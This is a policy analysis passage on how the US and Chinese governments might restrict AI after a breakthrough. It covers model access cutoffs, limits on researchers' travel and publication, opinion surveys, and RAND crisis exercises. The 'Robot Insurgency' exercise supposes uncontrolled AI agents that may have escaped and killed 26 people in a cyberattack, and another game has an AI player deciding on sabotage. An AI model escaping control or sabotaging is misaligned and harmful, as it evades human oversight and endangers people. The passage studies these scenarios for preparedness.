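A restriction is easiest to impose when few organisations have the technology. In June 2026 the government could reach every user of Fable 5 with one letter, because one company ran the model. If dozens of companies had offered something equivalent, or if anyone could have downloaded it, one letter would not have been enough. Early action is also more useful. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), finds that controls on dangerous AI can weaken even while the policy stays the same, and that export controls can buy time but may not contain a technology permanently. Sytsma argues that in the long run governments will need to control whatever allows a model to cause harm, more than the model itself. An official who accepted that would restrict laboratory-grown viruses or harden computer networks, and would have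 less reason to detain programmers.

As the technology spreads, a crackdown becomes harder and less worthwhile, but governments don't always give up for that reason. Britain kept its ban on exporting machinery for years after Belgium could make the machines. A government that believes secrecy can work for only a little longer also has a reason to hurry, and hurried restrictions tend to be broad.

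AI companies can make a crackdown more or less likely. They lose customers and foreign staff when governments close borders, and Nvidia has lobbied hard against limits on its chip sales to China. But companies can also bring restrictions on themselves or on one another. According to Lambert, Amazon, which was Anthropic's largest financial and technology partner, alerted the White House to the risk in Fable. Lambert also blames Anthropic's own warnings, as does the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus. Lambert guesses that if Anthropic hadn't repeatedly compared AI to nuclear weapons, the government would have waited another 6 to 12 months before acting this way, though that is hard to test.

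Some AI company staff have also called on governments, in an open letter, to "pace" the development of frontier AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), a response to that letter, favours preparing now, partly for fear that public anger over the disruption AI causes will otherwise lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would slow domestic AI development without restricting publication or researchers' travel, and local voters may care more about electricity bills and land than about the spread of training methods.

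Surveys show wide support for caution in general. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64% of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or opposed it altogether. Both surveys predate the events of 2026. They also asked about rules for a technology, and someone who wants AI companies to slow down may still object to the government taking a scientist's passport. Politicians can more safely infer that voters would tolerate limits on companies, as long as those limits don't take away products they use.

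Forecasters have published many estimates of when AGI will arrive but far fewer of how governments will respond, and no well-known forecasting question covers whether a state will stop AI researchers from travelling or publishing. The nearest substitute is a set of expert ratings in *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), which ranked ten tools the American government might use on AI for national security reasons. Research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls came first, followed by visa vetting. Secrecy orders on patents and voluntary screening of papers ranked lower. A "born secret" rule like the one for nuclear weapons came last, and the report called it very unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns.

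That order has held up well. The government has since used export controls and visa vetting much more, and still has no system for screening AI papers. The ranking was less accurate about the Defense Production Act. Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine how the government would apply the act to AI, apart from chips, but in October 2023 President Biden used it to make companies report their largest training runs. Fischer and colleagues also deliberately left out new laws and wartime powers, and noted that Congress could greatly expand the government's options if it became worried enough. Their ranking is therefore a better guide to ordinary politics than to the government's immediate response to a breakthrough.

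### What people did in simulated crises

Several organisations have used role-playing exercises to explore how officials would behave in that week. RAND runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". In a typical one, ten to sixteen people play the senior members of the American National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. They receive news of an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their staff have supposedly prepared, and recommend a response to the president. Then the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in the first year or so, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds.

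The closest match to an AGI Sputnik moment is the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times. Players first learned that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked the government for help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players often wanted to invest money and relax energy regulations. They also looked for ways to give the laboratories sensitive or even classified data. The report's main findings don't include limits on researchers' travel or on publication.

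The players' reaction was closer to 1958 than to 1946, but they disagreed about how far to go. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, and saw that it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Some wanted to obstruct China's progress as well as speed up America's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Everyone had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

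Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, starts with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a second report with that main title, describes four runs with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials. The players argued mostly about who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they would treat it as an act of war, but if an AI had escaped, they would need China's help to contain it. They knew they couldn't prepare fully for both. They were also more willing to take disruptive measures when they feared another attack.

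These players wanted to shut down infected machines, isolate data centres and protect power and water systems. They also thought they would need AI companies' experts to analyse the rogue agents, because most such experts work outside government. In a real emergency, that need could protect researchers, since officials would have a reason not to antagonise the laboratory engineers they depend on. It could also lead officials to keep those engineers nearby.

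In a third scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. These players came closer to discussing a crackdown, debating whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and how to balance security against scientific and commercial progress. Their highest priority, though, was better monitoring for new diseases. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND's European branch and its partners ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in a simulated AI emergency.

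Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that academics have developed since 2019, covers years of competition instead of a single emergency. Players act as governments, including the United States and China, or as AI companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. The lead facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. States often agreed to limit the dangers, but their agreements tended to be fragile, and theft of AI technology repeatedly changed the course of play. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the project supports the growing fear that runaway competition will drive people to adopt unsafe technology.

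Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 of their own exercises for *AI 2027*. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a game of this kind. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became steadily more capable, and Adler rolled dice to help decide how it would behave. Because each round covers so much time, players think about races, sabotage and treaties, and have little occasion to decide whether a particular engineer may attend a conference abroad.

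All these exercises are weak evidence about travel and publication bans. The designers choose the trigger, and RAND's also supply a set of options, so players may never mention a measure that nobody suggested. Players don't have to face voters, judges or angry companies afterwards. Many were analysts rather than officials, and people who accept an invitation to an AI exercise probably take AI more seriously than the average minister. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. RAND's American exercises also can't show how the Chinese leadership would react.

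The tabletop runs give some reason to doubt that experienced people turn to exit bans or censorship as soon as AGI comes up. But on a Friday evening in June 2026, the actual American government cut off foreigners from a commercial product, a step that doesn't closely resemble any of these responses. It acted on a narrow technical report about a company it already distrusted. An exercise whose players have no old quarrels would be unlikely to reproduce that.

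### Which measures are likely

The judgements below assume a breakthrough that convinces a government's leaders that human-level AI is near, within the next few years.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting foreigners off from a leading model | Likely | Plausible, and likely if the model is the world's best |
| Limits on foreign researchers' entry | Likely, aimed mainly at China | Possible, but of little importance |
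| Vetting and travel rules for staff on state projects | Likely | Very likely |
| Exit restrictions beyond such projects | Unlikely for citizens, plausible for some foreigners | Already in use and likely to spread |
| Ban on releasing the strongest open weights | Plausible | Plausible |
| Compulsory review of AI papers | Unlikely, except in narrow fields | Plausible |
| Halt to development at home | Very unlikely without China | Very unlikely without the United States |

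The United States will probably restrict access to models again, because it has done so once, needs no new law to try, and can target a single company. A serious hacking incident would make this more likely, and strong competition from Chinese models would make it less likely. China has less reason to cut off foreigners while its companies are trying to win users abroad with models that aren't the best. If one of those companies took the lead, China would have more reason to keep the technology secret than to win users abroad.

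Limits on entry are politically easy in the United States because the people they affect can't vote. Presidents of both parties have imposed them. The main opposition would come from laboratories that need foreign staff, and these laboratories might win exemptions for their own employees. China employs few foreign AI researchers, so it would gain little by excluding them.

Staff who join a government project would face strict rules in either the United States or China. In the United States, this depends on the government setting up such a project rather than hiring the laboratories as contractors. The project would also need researchers to volunteer. Fischer and colleagues point out that a law for bringing industry experts into government in an emergency relies on people applying, and that many leading AI researchers have objected to military work. A frightening breakthrough might change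 their minds, as war changed the minds of physicists in 1940. Chinese officials can put more pressure on researchers and already hold some of their passports.

China is far more likely than the United States to extend exit restrictions to people who have never joined a state project. It has the administrative machinery and has used it on private companies, and its courts are unlikely to interfere. Its main constraint is the need to attract talent from abroad. American officials might stop a few foreign engineers from leaving if they suspected the engineers of carrying secrets to a rival. General exit restrictions on citizens would face hostile judges and offend voters who have never thought they needed the government's permission to travel.

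The likelihood of a crackdown is hardest to judge for open-weight models. Lambert expects Washington to take similarly aggressive action against an open model between three months and two years after June 2026, and thinks it may soon ban imports of such models. A disaster traced to a downloaded model would make a ban on release much more likely. Without such a disaster, Washington has to weigh the danger against its wish for American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Beijing has a similar conflict, which would become much sharper if a Chinese laboratory built the best model in the world.

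A general system for reviewing papers before publication is unlikely in the United States, because it would face legal challenges, opposition from universities and too many manuscripts. Voluntary screening in a narrow field, such as AI for designing viruses, seems more plausible. China could do more with less publicity, because its research institutions already check sensitive papers for state secrets before publication. Officials could add AI training methods to the topics that need approval, and foreigners might notice only that certain laboratories had stopped publishing.

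Neither country is likely to stop development at home while the other continues, and Goertzel and Pitt's argument still holds on this point. A joint halt would require both governments to fear AI more than they fear each other, and to trust inspections of each other's data centres. An accident that was clearly caused by an AI system and harmed both countries could create that fear. An impressive new model from one country would be more likely to push the other to build faster.
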